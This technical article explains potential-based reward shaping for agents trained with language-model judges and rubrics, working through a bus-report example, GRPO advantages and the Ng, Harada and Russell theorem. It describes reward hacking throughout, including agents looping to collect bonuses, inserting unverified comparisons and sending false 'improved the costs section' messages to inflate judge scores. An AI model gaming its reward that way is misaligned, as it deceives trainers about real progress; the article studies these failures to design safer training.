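# Potential-based reward shaping with language-model judges: when the best policy stays the same

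## Judges, rubrics and the rewards an agent is trained on

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring how well it does with numerical rewards and making actions followed by high rewards more likely. Learning is slow when rewards are rare, so engineers often add smaller ones along the way, which is called reward shaping. But a program may then do best by collecting the small rewards and never finishing the task. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that one kind of addition, potential-based shaping, never changes which behaviour is best. Each extra reward is a difference between the scores of successive situations. In the classical setting, a person writes the formula for these scores. Now a language model often supplies them by reading the program's work and applying written criteria, and it is not obvious that the guarantee still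 holds.

### A report-writing agent as a decision process

Suppose a city council wants to know whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. An agent (here a language model that can search the web, open pages and edit a document) works on the question for dozens of turns and submits a report. A second language model grades the report. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write research reports in much this way, with about seven grading criteria per task.

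The standard mathematical description of such work is the Markov decision process. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives it six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

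An action in the bus case is one whole turn, such as a search, an edit to the draft, or the final submission. The state is harder to define. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) conditions the agent's choice on the full history of the attempt: the task, every earlier action and all the results. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses a more compact state: a memory, a plan and the current draft. Either may leave out something that affects what happens next, such as a website being about to go down, which is why *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) treats these agents as seeing only part of the state. For now, the state of the bus task is the history so far, including the draft.

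A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses its next action. In this case it is the language model itself, which gives each possible next turn some probability. The return of one attempt is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If the only reward is 0.725 for a report submitted on the twentieth turn, and γ is 0.99, the return is 0.725 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.60. If γ is 1, the return is 0.725. An optimal policy, of which there may be several, has the highest expected return, averaged over randomness in the environment and in the policy.

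### How a judge turns criteria into a number

An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's output or actions. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes the simplest setups, in which the judge picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer on a fixed scale. A rubric is a list of written criteria, often weighted, that makes the scoring more detailed. The judge typically scores each criterion separately. Here is a rubric for the bus report.

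| Criterion | Weight | Mark out of 4 | Mark ÷ 4 | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives purchase and running costs for both kinds of bus, with sources | 1.0 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Explains how cold weather affects the range of electric buses | 0.7 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Compares the city with one that has already switched | 0.3 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The products add up to 1.45 and the weights to 2.0, so the report earns 1.45 ÷ 2.0 = 0.725. In general, with weights wₖ and marks sₖ between 0 and 1, the reward is Σwₖsₖ ÷ Σwₖ. Zhu and colleagues use the same five-level scale. The weights come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which assigns them to criteria labelled essential, important and optional. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark. That worked better in their experiments, and they found fixed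 weights brittle, but the explicit sum shows how much each criterion contributed to the 0.725.

The score depends a good deal on seemingly minor choices, such as how many levels each criterion has. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes switching from three levels per criterion to yes-or-no verdicts because judges agreed less with one another, and with human experts, about "partially satisfied". Under yes-or-no marking, the bus report earns 0.85 if three out of four on costs counts as a yes, and 0.35 if it counts as a no. Ties also become common. For example, a report that meets only the cost criterion scores 0.5, and so does a report that omits costs and meets the other two.

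How much a criterion counts also depends on how far apart the judge scores answers that meet it and answers that don't. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measure the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that truly meet a criterion and for those that do not. The effective weight is the stated weight times that gap. Suppose the judge gives 4 to answers that meet the cost criterion and 0 to those that don't, but 3 and 2 for cold weather. Meeting the cost criterion then adds 0.5 to the reward, while meeting the cold-weather criterion adds about 0.09 instead of the 0.35 that its weight suggests. Rescaling the marks to give every criterion the same gap, the natural fix, made the rankings worse in the paper's main test. Even though Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale, the share of answer groups that the judge ranked entirely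 correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion.

Some noise does cancel. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* that if a judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the total shrinks by a factor of (Σwₖ)² ÷ Σwₖ². For the bus rubric that is 4 ÷ 1.58, so its three unequally weighted criteria reduce the variance about as much as two and a half equally weighted ones would. But the errors may not be independent. Wolfe lists several known biases of LLM judges, including a preference for longer answers and for text that the judge itself generated, and such a preference can push the scores on every criterion in the same direction.

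### One reward at the end, or one at every turn

In the setup described so far, the agent receives a sparse reward, meaning it gets nothing until it submits. A dense reward gives a number for every turn, or for most turns. For example, the judge might read the draft after each edit or score each search for relevance. Some developers train a separate process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning or action. Others apply a rubric to the steps. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats this approach as a separate class.

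Sparse rewards make long tasks hard because a single number has to score many decisions. Zhang puts typical agent attempts at between ten and more than a hundred turns, and one of the models that Hou and colleagues trained averaged 83.7 turns on software tasks. Suppose the bus agent misreads a price table on turn 3 and then does sixty sensible things. The report's low mark counts against all sixty as much as against the misreading. Enough attempts would reveal the difference, since sensible searches also occur in attempts that produce good reports, but each attempt takes dozens of calls to a large model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of work on long-running agents, says that a single final reward gives a sparser and noisier signal per step as tasks lengthen. Which remedy works best seems to depend on the model. In one study that the review describes, smaller models gained from rewards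 introduced in stages, while larger ones learned faster from simpler dense rewards.

There is a second difficulty, and it comes from the training method. Many current systems use GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The agent makes a group of G attempts at the same task, and each attempt i receives a reward Rᵢ. The method then computes an advantage for each attempt:

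Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes actions more likely if their attempt has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that in the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets the same advantage, with no discounting.

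Suppose the agent writes the bus report four times. We first assume that each report earns a reward of 1 if its rubric score is at least 0.7 and 0 otherwise.

| Group of four attempts | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report passes | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| No report passes | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| No report passes, but the agent earns its rubric score | 0.50, 0.35, 0.15, 0 | 0.25 | 0.19 | +1.31, +0.53, −0.53, −1.31 |

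When no report passes, every advantage is zero and the rewards do not change the policy. (Standard GRPO also has a term that keeps the model close to a reference copy. That term still acts, but it carries no information about buses.) Even if one of the four attempts found all the costs and another read nothing relevant, the update treats them alike. The advantages are also zero when every report passes, though the agent then has less to learn.

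Such groups can be common. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that about 40% of training attempts had zero advantage on ALFWorld, a benchmark of text-based household tasks. Because the training loss averages over the whole batch, those attempts also dilute the signal from the rest. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse model will fail more problems whatever the cause.

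An intervention by Hou and colleagues is more informative. They classed 1,771 of their 3,200 software training tasks as hard, and the starting model solved 0.2% of these. Ordinary GRPO raised that to 6.4%. They then had a stronger model propose short corrections partway through failed attempts, let the agent continue, and trained on the corrections that led to success. This raised the figure to 15.4%. Some of the gain must come from the stronger model's knowledge, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the missing signal, but it suggests that many of the failed attempts were close to succeeding.

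The last row of the table shows why rubrics appeal to people who train agents. Partial credit ranks four failures, and training can start from that ranking. Scores for individual steps can also separate two attempts whose final reports earn the same mark. *TRCA* (2026), a method that applies rubrics to an agent's steps, sets the outcome-based advantage to zero when all the final results tie, so the step scores become the main signal. On the hardest tasks, the added reward therefore largely determines what the agent learns, which makes any fault in it matter more.

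### Reward hacking, and the question for shaping

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. The bus agent might learn to add a sentence about some other city's electric buses, true or not, because the judge tends to accept it as a comparison. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of the underlying problem. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies such that switching from one to the other raises the expected return under one function and lowers it under the other.

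Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the second. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal. This result depends on limiting the robot to a short list of choices. They prove that when all random policies are allowed, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. A rubric score will hardly ever match the council's true preferences that closely, so in this strict sense it is almost certainly hackable. Experiments are needed to measure how badly agents exploit real judges.

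Shaping can itself change which policy is best, even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the base reward, whose optimal policies we want to preserve, is the final rubric score, and γ is 1. The agent can research for thirty turns with an empty draft, then write and submit a report worth 0.9. Or it can write a draft worth 0.4 from memory on the first turn and submit it unchanged on the thirty-first. Under the base reward, researching is better, by 0.9 to 0.4. Now suppose we add the judge's score of the current draft as an extra reward on each of the first thirty turns. Researching still earns 0.9, because an empty draft scores 0, but the hasty draft earns 30 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 12.4 and becomes the better policy.

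Adding judged intermediate rewards to a long task is policy-invariant if it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. A policy-invariant addition doesn't necessarily speed up learning. For example, an extra reward of zero on every turn changes neither the optimal policies nor the speed of learning.

Invariance also does not depend on whether the judge is right. It preserves whatever policy is best under the base reward, so if the base reward is a judge's final mark, it preserves the judge's mistakes too. Zhu and colleagues give some idea of how common such mistakes are. They took 750 reports, made a copy of each with three to five factual claims replaced by plausible false ones, and had a judge score both versions against their rubrics. The original scored higher in 93.9% of the pairs. In the other 46, the corrupted report scored at least as high, and a shaping reward that preserved the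 optimal policies would not correct those marks.

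## The theorem: which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They added a reward for riding towards the goal but did not punish riding away from it. The agent learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credits this failure with motivating the theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999.

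The same incentive appears in a simpler version of the bus task. The agent starts with an empty notes file. One step of research fills the file with cost figures, and one more step writes and submits the report. The only reward is 1, for a successful report. The agent can also delete its notes, which puts it back where it started. It has ten steps, and γ is 1. A judge scores the empty file 0.2 and the full file 0.6.

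Suppose the developer rewards the agent with 0.4, the rise in the judge's score, each time it fills the file, and subtracts nothing when it deletes the notes. Filling and deleting takes two steps and earns 0.4. The agent can do this four times, fill the file once more and submit on the tenth step, for a total of 4 × 0.4 + 0.4 + 1 = 3.0. Filling the file once and then submitting the report earns only 0.4 + 1 = 1.4.

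Now suppose the developer adds the change in score to the reward at every step, so that deleting the notes reduces the reward by 0.4, and counts the score as 0 once the attempt is over. Submitting a successful report from the full file then gives a reward of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

| Route | Base reward | With 0.4 for each filling | With the change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill, submit | 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
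| Fill, delete, fill, submit | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Fill and delete four times, fill, submit | 1 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Fill and delete five times, run out of steps | 0 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Do nothing for ten steps | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

In the last column, the loops add no reward, and every route ends up exactly 0.2 below its base reward. The one-way bonus makes the most wasteful successful route the best. With this bonus, no step limit and γ = 0.99, filling and deleting forever would be worth about 20.1, while going straight to the report would be worth 1.39, so the best policy would never submit anything.

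### The theorem and its proof

Ng and colleagues proved that paying differences works in general. Let the potential, Φ, be any function that assigns a number to each state. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, add this shaping reward to the base reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A policy is then optimal under the new reward exactly when it is optimal under the old one. This holds for any base reward and any transition probabilities, even if Φ does not measure progress at all. But Φ must be a fixed function of the state, which is a real restriction when a language model supplies its values.

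The proof is a matter of adding up. Take an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. Such a sum "telescopes": everything cancels except the two ends. If G is the return under the base reward and G′ the return with shaping, then

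G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the attempt ends, we set the potential of its final state to 0 and the middle term disappears. If it goes on forever, the term approaches 0 as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ stays within fixed limits. Either way, G′ = G − Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so shaping subtracts the same number, the average of Φ over the starting states, from every policy's expected return. This cannot change which policy has the highest expected return.

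This rule also removes the advantage of the hasty bus report, which became the better choice when the agent earned its current draft's score on every turn. If the draft's score is the potential instead, writing the hasty draft earns 0.4, leaving it unchanged for the next 29 turns earns nothing, and submitting it earns the base reward of 0.4 minus the lost potential of 0.4, which is 0. The hasty report totals 0.4 and careful research totals 0.9, the same as under the base reward.

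By the same argument, the added reward preserves the whole ranking of policies and the gaps between them, so a policy that falls 0.05 short of the best still falls 0.05 short. This is useful because a language model of a given size cannot carry out every conceivable policy, and the best policy among those it can carry out stays the same.

Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In the original proof, Ng and colleagues showed that shaping changes Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action available in a state loses the same amount, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. For γ = 1, they also assume that every policy eventually reaches an end state, which a step limit guarantees. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had already established a similar result in 1975 and called it the transformation method.

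The guarantee fails if the γ in front of Φ(s′) is left out, which is an easy mistake to make. Suppose γ is 0.99, the bus agent has no step limit, and a submitted report succeeds half the time, so submitting earns 0.5 on average. If the added reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), submitting from the full file, where Φ is 0.6, has an expected return of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, while waiting returns 0. The best policy is then to wait forever. With the γ included, each step of waiting adds a reward of 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.006. Waiting forever therefore has a discounted return of −0.6, compared with −0.1 for submitting, so submitting is better by 0.5, the same margin as under the base reward.

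### Why no other addition is safe in every task

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then for some transition probabilities and some base reward, adding it makes a worse policy optimal.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) borrows a term from physics and calls an added reward conservative if all endless routes from the same state collect the same discounted total of it. An attempt that ends counts as one that stays in its final state forever. Suppose an added reward is not conservative, so that from some state one route collects 0.5 of it and another collects 0.3. If the second route is better by 0.1 under the base reward, the addition makes the first route better by 0.1, and an agent that can choose between them should now take the wrong one. An addition that leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the base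 reward must therefore be conservative.

It remains to show that a conservative addition is always a difference of potentials. Let C(s) be the total that every route from s collects. A route that moves from s to s′ collects F(s, s′) at once and γC(s′) later, so C(s) = F(s, s′) + γC(s′). Rearranging gives F(s, s′) = C(s) − γC(s′), and setting Φ = −C gives F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The weak point is the phrase "an agent that can choose". The 1999 converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the task works, so any action might lead from any state to any other. Designers usually know more. In a maze, they may be unsure where the walls are but know that nobody can jump from one corner to the opposite one. Jenner and colleagues proved the converse under a weaker assumption, which is that whenever two next states are both possible from some state, one action could conceivably lead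 to the first and a different action to the second. This assumption holds in the maze, and it seems reasonable for an agent that decides for itself whether to search or to write.

However, the converse concerns added rewards that must be safe across a whole range of tasks and base rewards. In a particular task, other added rewards can be harmless too. For example, if the bus agent could not delete its notes, it could collect the 0.4 bonus only once. Successful attempts would earn 1.4 and failed ones at most 0.4, so the best policies would stay the same. An intermediate reward that is not a difference of potentials therefore needs an argument specific to the task, such as a reason why the agent cannot repeat the rewarded step.

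### Where attempts end

For attempts that end, the proof relied on setting the final potential to 0. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that shaping can otherwise change the best policy. In his example, an agent chooses between a final state with a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another with no base reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the first earns 100 + 10γ and entering the second earns 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

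A judge that scores every state it is given can unintentionally produce the same effect. A step limit is enough, because the state in which the agent runs out of steps is also a final state. Suppose again that γ = 1 and the agent has ten steps, that a submitted report succeeds half the time, and that the developer sets the potential to 0 after a submission but forgets to do so when the agent runs out of steps. An agent that fills its file and waits for the limit keeps the potential of 0.6, so its return is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. An agent that submits has an expected return of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Waiting is now the better policy, although it earns nothing under the base reward.

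The correct rule can look wrong in the training logs because it penalizes the agent on the step that completes the task. This penalty cancels the shaping reward the agent collected earlier. Grześ had previously suggested making the last shaping reward zero instead, but he later pointed out that this only moves the problem back one step, because the potential of the second-to-last state is then left over and the agent can choose that state too. A state needs a potential of 0 only in attempts that end there, and it can keep its usual value in attempts that pass through it and continue.

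The one exception is when γ is 1 and every ending has the same potential. The leftover term is then the same for every attempt, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Grześ derived this only for γ = 1, and it fails with discounting because the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on the length of the attempt. Suppose γ is 0.99, and the bus agent can submit a report worth 0.5 on turn 5 or one worth 0.8 on turn 40. Discounted, these are worth 0.48 and 0.54, so the longer attempt is better. Now suppose the judge rates completeness and gives every submitted report a potential of 1. This adds 0.99⁵ = 0.95 to the short attempt and 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.67 to the long one, for totals of 1.43 and 1.21 (before subtracting Φ(s₀) from both), so the short attempt now scores higher. A negative potential favors longer attempts instead. If both reports are worth 0.5, the agent should submit on turn 5, but if every ending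 has a potential of −1, the totals are −0.47 for the short attempt and −0.33 for the long one.

### Reference models and single responses

The training term that keeps a language model close to a reference copy is usually a KL penalty, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. For an action a in state s, it is

β log(π(a|s) ÷ π_ref(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the probability that the current model gives to the action, π_ref(a|s) is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training then maximizes the expected return minus the expected sum of these penalties.

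The theorem still holds with the KL penalty, because the penalty depends on the policy and the states it visits but not on Φ. Shaping still lowers the objective by the same amount for every policy, the average of Φ(s₀), so the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves a closely related result for agents that earn a bonus for entropy, meaning for keeping their choices random. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy of such an agent unchanged. The KL penalty fits this setting because it amounts to an entropy bonus plus an extra base reward of β log π_ref(a|s).

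Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged if there is no penalty, but can change it if there is one. Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to two possible answers, which earn rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 1. With the penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(reward ÷ β), so it picks the better answer 73% of the time. Doubling the rewards raises that to 88%, while adding 5 to both original rewards leaves it at 73%.

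Under the theorem, the only shaping reward allowed in this example is the same number added to both answers. Many developers treat a whole response as one action, so the prompt is the starting state and the attempt ends once the model has written its answer. The final potential is 0, so the shaping reward is γ × 0 − Φ(prompt) = −Φ(prompt). This constant can differ between prompts, but it cannot depend on the answer, so it cannot guide the model towards a better one. A bonus of 0.1 for reports that contain a table, for instance, depends on the answer and would lift a report worth 0.70 above one worth 0.75 that has no table.

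The theorem requires all final states to have the same potential. Without this condition it would be false, because each response leads to its own final state, and any bonus, including the one for tables, would then count as a difference of potentials. Shaping can therefore offer guidance only if the developer divides the work into several steps and scores the states in between.

### Other changes that preserve behaviour

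Potential-based shaping is one of several ways to change a reward without changing the best behaviour. Skalse and colleagues sorted these by what each preserves. One of them, S′-redistribution (S′ stands for the next state), moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, if a search finds a useful page half the time, a reward of 0.2 when it does and nothing when it doesn't has the same average as a reward of 0.1 for every search.

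The table below combines their results with a condition for leaving the ranking of all policies unchanged, from *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a paper on inferring rewards from behaviour. Each row applies to a single task with known transition probabilities.

| What has to stay the same | Changes to the reward that preserve it |
|---|---|
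| The set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| The ranking of all policies | Potential-based shaping, redistribution, multiplying by a positive number |
| The best policy with an entropy bonus of fixed size | Potential-based shaping, redistribution |
| Preferences between gambles over whole attempts | Potential-based shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, multiplying by a positive number, changing rewards that the agent can never reach |

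The first row allows by far the most changes. However, checking that a change keeps the same actions optimal requires knowing which actions are optimal, and an engineer who knew that would have little need to train the agent. Such a change can also reorder the other policies. Suppose three policies are worth 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and a change to the reward makes them worth 1, 0.2 and 0.6. The best policy is the same, but a model that cannot carry it out will now choose the third policy, which is the worst under the original reward. Skalse and colleagues suggest for a similar reason that preserving the whole ranking may be prudent, since many training methods are not guaranteed to find the best policy.

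The last row has an extra condition because whole attempts may start in different states. Shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return, so if one prompt has a potential of 0.2 and another 0.6, their returns shift by different amounts and are no longer comparable. Attempts at the same prompt remain comparable. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a change to the reward adds the same constant to the return of every attempt from a given state if and only if the change is potential-based shaping.

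Redistribution is also tied to one set of transition probabilities. If the search tool improves and finds a useful page every time, the reward of 0.2 per useful page becomes worth twice as much as the 0.1 per search. Potential-based shaping doesn't have this weakness as long as the developer computes it from the state the agent reaches. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it can acquire the weakness. Suppose research always fills the notes file, and the developer attaches the shaping reward of 0.4 to searching. This makes no difference until the search tool starts to fail. The agent then collects 0.4 for every failed search while its file stays empty, and it can keep searching indefinitely.

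### Speed, and training that stops early

Bahrpeyma separates two questions about shaping: whether a solution to the modified task also solves the original one, and whether the modified task is easier to learn. The theorem answers the first question for fixed potentials, but there is much less theory about the second.

The experiments in the 1999 paper show shaping at its most helpful. In one, an agent crosses a square grid from one corner to the opposite corner and loses 1 point per step. Each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Ng and colleagues reasoned that an agent heading for the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential. In a second grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential was based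 on how many it had already collected. They report that such potentials can cut learning time substantially. However, the quality of a bus report is harder to work out than a distance on a grid.

The ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state, meaning the expected return from there under the best policy. With that potential, an optimal action earns 0 on average and a mistake is penalized in full immediately. For example, if the bus agent deletes its notes with one step left, it can no longer succeed, so it loses 1 at that step. Knowing these values would require solving the task first, so in practice the potential is a guess at them. The course notes cite a result by Wiewiora (2003) that an agent that learns estimates of Q can get the same advantages by starting with Φ added to its estimates. The agent gets a head start if the guess is good, but has to unlearn it if the guess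 is bad.

Suppose the judge wrongly scores the empty file 0.6 and the full one 0.2. Every successful attempt now has a return of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and every failed one has −0.6, so submitting a good report is still the best policy, by the same margin of 1. But an agent that learns from one step at a time first gets a reward of −0.4 for doing research. It may stop doing research before it has ever submitted a report, and if training ends then, it will have learned less than it would have without shaping.

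## What the theorem requires when a language model scores the states

The proof doesn't assume that the potential is accurate, so a language model can score every state wrongly without changing which policy is best, as long as its scores are a fixed function of the state and terminal states score 0. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) builds a training method on this fact. A language model splits the task into subgoals and scores, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to the current one. Changes in that score become the shaping reward. The paper contrasts this method with Text2Reward and Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward function as code, so its mistakes can change which policy is best.

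Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, conclude that a small vision-language model is good enough as the judge. They show it pairs of images from simulated robot tasks, ask which image is closer to the goal, and train a second model to turn the answers into a score for each image. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, used such scores as the reward itself, so they had to be accurate. Müller and Kudenko instead use them as a potential, added to a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so wrong answers lengthen training rather than worsen the final policy. They also keep the potential below 0.9, so the step that completes the task always earns at least 0.1. The theorem doesn't require this limit, but the limit keeps the agent from being penalized when it succeeds.

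Both methods call a language model while the agent is training, and the model's scores may not be a fixed function of the state.

### When the state is the whole transcript

The state of the bus task is the history so far, so the judge may need to read all of it. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that shaping with a potential Φ that depends on the history preserves the best policy. The term added to the reward is γΦ(h′) − Φ(h), where h is the history before a step and h′ is the history after it, and the potentials cancel as before.

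The trouble is that almost any reward now has this form. Take any extra rewards f₁, f₂, f₃, … that depend only on what has happened so far. Let γ be 1, and let Φ be the total of the extra rewards up to that point. Then the change in potential on step n is

Φ(hₙ) − Φ(hₙ₋₁) = (f₁ + … + fₙ) − (f₁ + … + fₙ₋₁) = fₙ

which is the extra reward we started with.

This includes the reward of 0.4 per turn that let the hasty bus report earn 12.4. The running total of these rewards can be written as a potential, which is 0.4 after the first turn, 0.8 after the second and 12 after the thirtieth. If the developer leaves the potential at 12 when the agent submits, the hasty report still earns 12.4. If the developer sets it to 0, the last step earns 0.4 − 12 = −11.6, and the hasty report earns 12 − 11.6 = 0.4, as it does under the base reward. Both versions reward the first thirty turns with the same differences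 of a potential, so whether the shaping is safe depends only on the last step.

A transcript can only grow. If the state is just the notes file, deleting the notes returns the agent to an earlier state, but in a transcript the deletion is one more entry. The agent never returns to an earlier transcript, and only one route leads to each, so there are no loops that could show that a reward is bad. Describing a step reward as "potential-based over the full history" therefore gives no reason to think it safe.

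The construction also works for γ below 1 if Φ after n steps equals the discounted running total divided by γⁿ. In an attempt that never ends, this Φ can grow without bound, and the last term of the proof then no longer approaches 0.

A judge's score of the transcript stays between 0 and 1, unlike a running total. If the developer forgets to set the final potential to zero, an attempt can gain at most 1 from the mistake. That is much less than 12, but the final marks also lie between 0 and 1, so it is still enough to put the worst report ahead of the best.

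Some methods use the running total on purpose. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, describe one from their earlier work that gives any extra reward as it comes, provided it does not depend on later actions, and subtracts the accumulated total on the last step. A variant subtracts each reward after a fixed delay. They tested both on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are very rare, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations as the extra reward. Neither did better than giving the bonus without subtracting it later, nor did a third safe method, which fades the bonus out during training. One plausible reason, visible in the bus example, is that the agent can learn very little from a last step of −11.6 about whether its report was worth 0.4 or 0.9.

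### Noisy scores

A language model may score the same draft 0.6 on one call and 0.5 on the next. This doesn't matter if the developer stores the score added when the agent enters a state and subtracts the same number when it leaves, because the two cancel exactly, however wrong the score was. If the developer instead calls the judge again when the agent leaves, with an error of e on arrival and e′ on departure, an error of e − e′ remains after the subtraction.

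*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) tested an extreme case of stored noise. The agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. It lost 1 point per step and earned 100 at the goal. Each time it entered a square, the program drew a new potential at random between 0 and 50, then subtracted the same number when the agent left. The agent still learned the 41-step route, even when the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal. Both kinds of noise made learning slower than it was without shaping. The maze was small enough for the agent to keep a table of values for every square, so the experiment confirms the cancellation but doesn't show that a language model could learn despite so much noise.

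With separate calls, the effect on the best policy depends on the kind of error. If the errors average 0 whatever the agent has done, the expected return of every policy shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the same, but the returns of single attempts become less informative. For example, the thirty states between the start and the submission of a bus report are each scored twice, which takes sixty calls. If each call has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, these errors and the starting score's error give the return a standard deviation of about 0.78, more than the 0.5 by which careful research beats the hasty draft. With stored scores, only the starting score's error remains, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

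Errors that depend on the action are worse. Suppose the arrival call shows the judge the agent's latest message, "I have now improved the section on costs", and the departure call shows only the draft. If the message raises the score by 0.05, the agent gains 0.05 each time it sends such a message, whether or not the message is true, and 1.5 after thirty of them. Storing the arrival score and reusing it at departure removes this incentive too, because the next step subtracts the same inflated score.

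A failed call to the judge can have the same effect. Hounwanou and colleagues warn that the guarantee weakens if more than about 1% of the judge's outputs are malformed or out of range. How the developer handles these failures matters more than their exact share. Suppose the call fails when the bus agent fills its file, and the developer gives no shaping reward for that step. The agent misses its 0.4 for filling the file but still loses 0.6 when it submits. If long drafts cause more failures, training will favor short ones. The developer can avoid this problem by recording any default number as the potential and subtracting that same number later.

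Rewarding rises in the score and ignoring falls, on the grounds that falls are probably noise, also fails because the agent then collects reward from noise. If the agent leaves its draft unchanged and the judge scores it afresh every turn, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.1, the rises alone add an average of about 0.056 to the reward per turn, or 1.7 over thirty turns.

### Judges and rubrics that change during training

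Developers often revise a rubric or retrain a judge partway through training. Some researchers used to think that the potential had to settle down before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko proved otherwise, and the potentials in their maze never settled. The shaping reward has to be

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent reached state s and t′ the time at which it reached s′. Each state keeps the score it had when the agent arrived, so the sum telescopes as before, again with a potential of 0 at the end.

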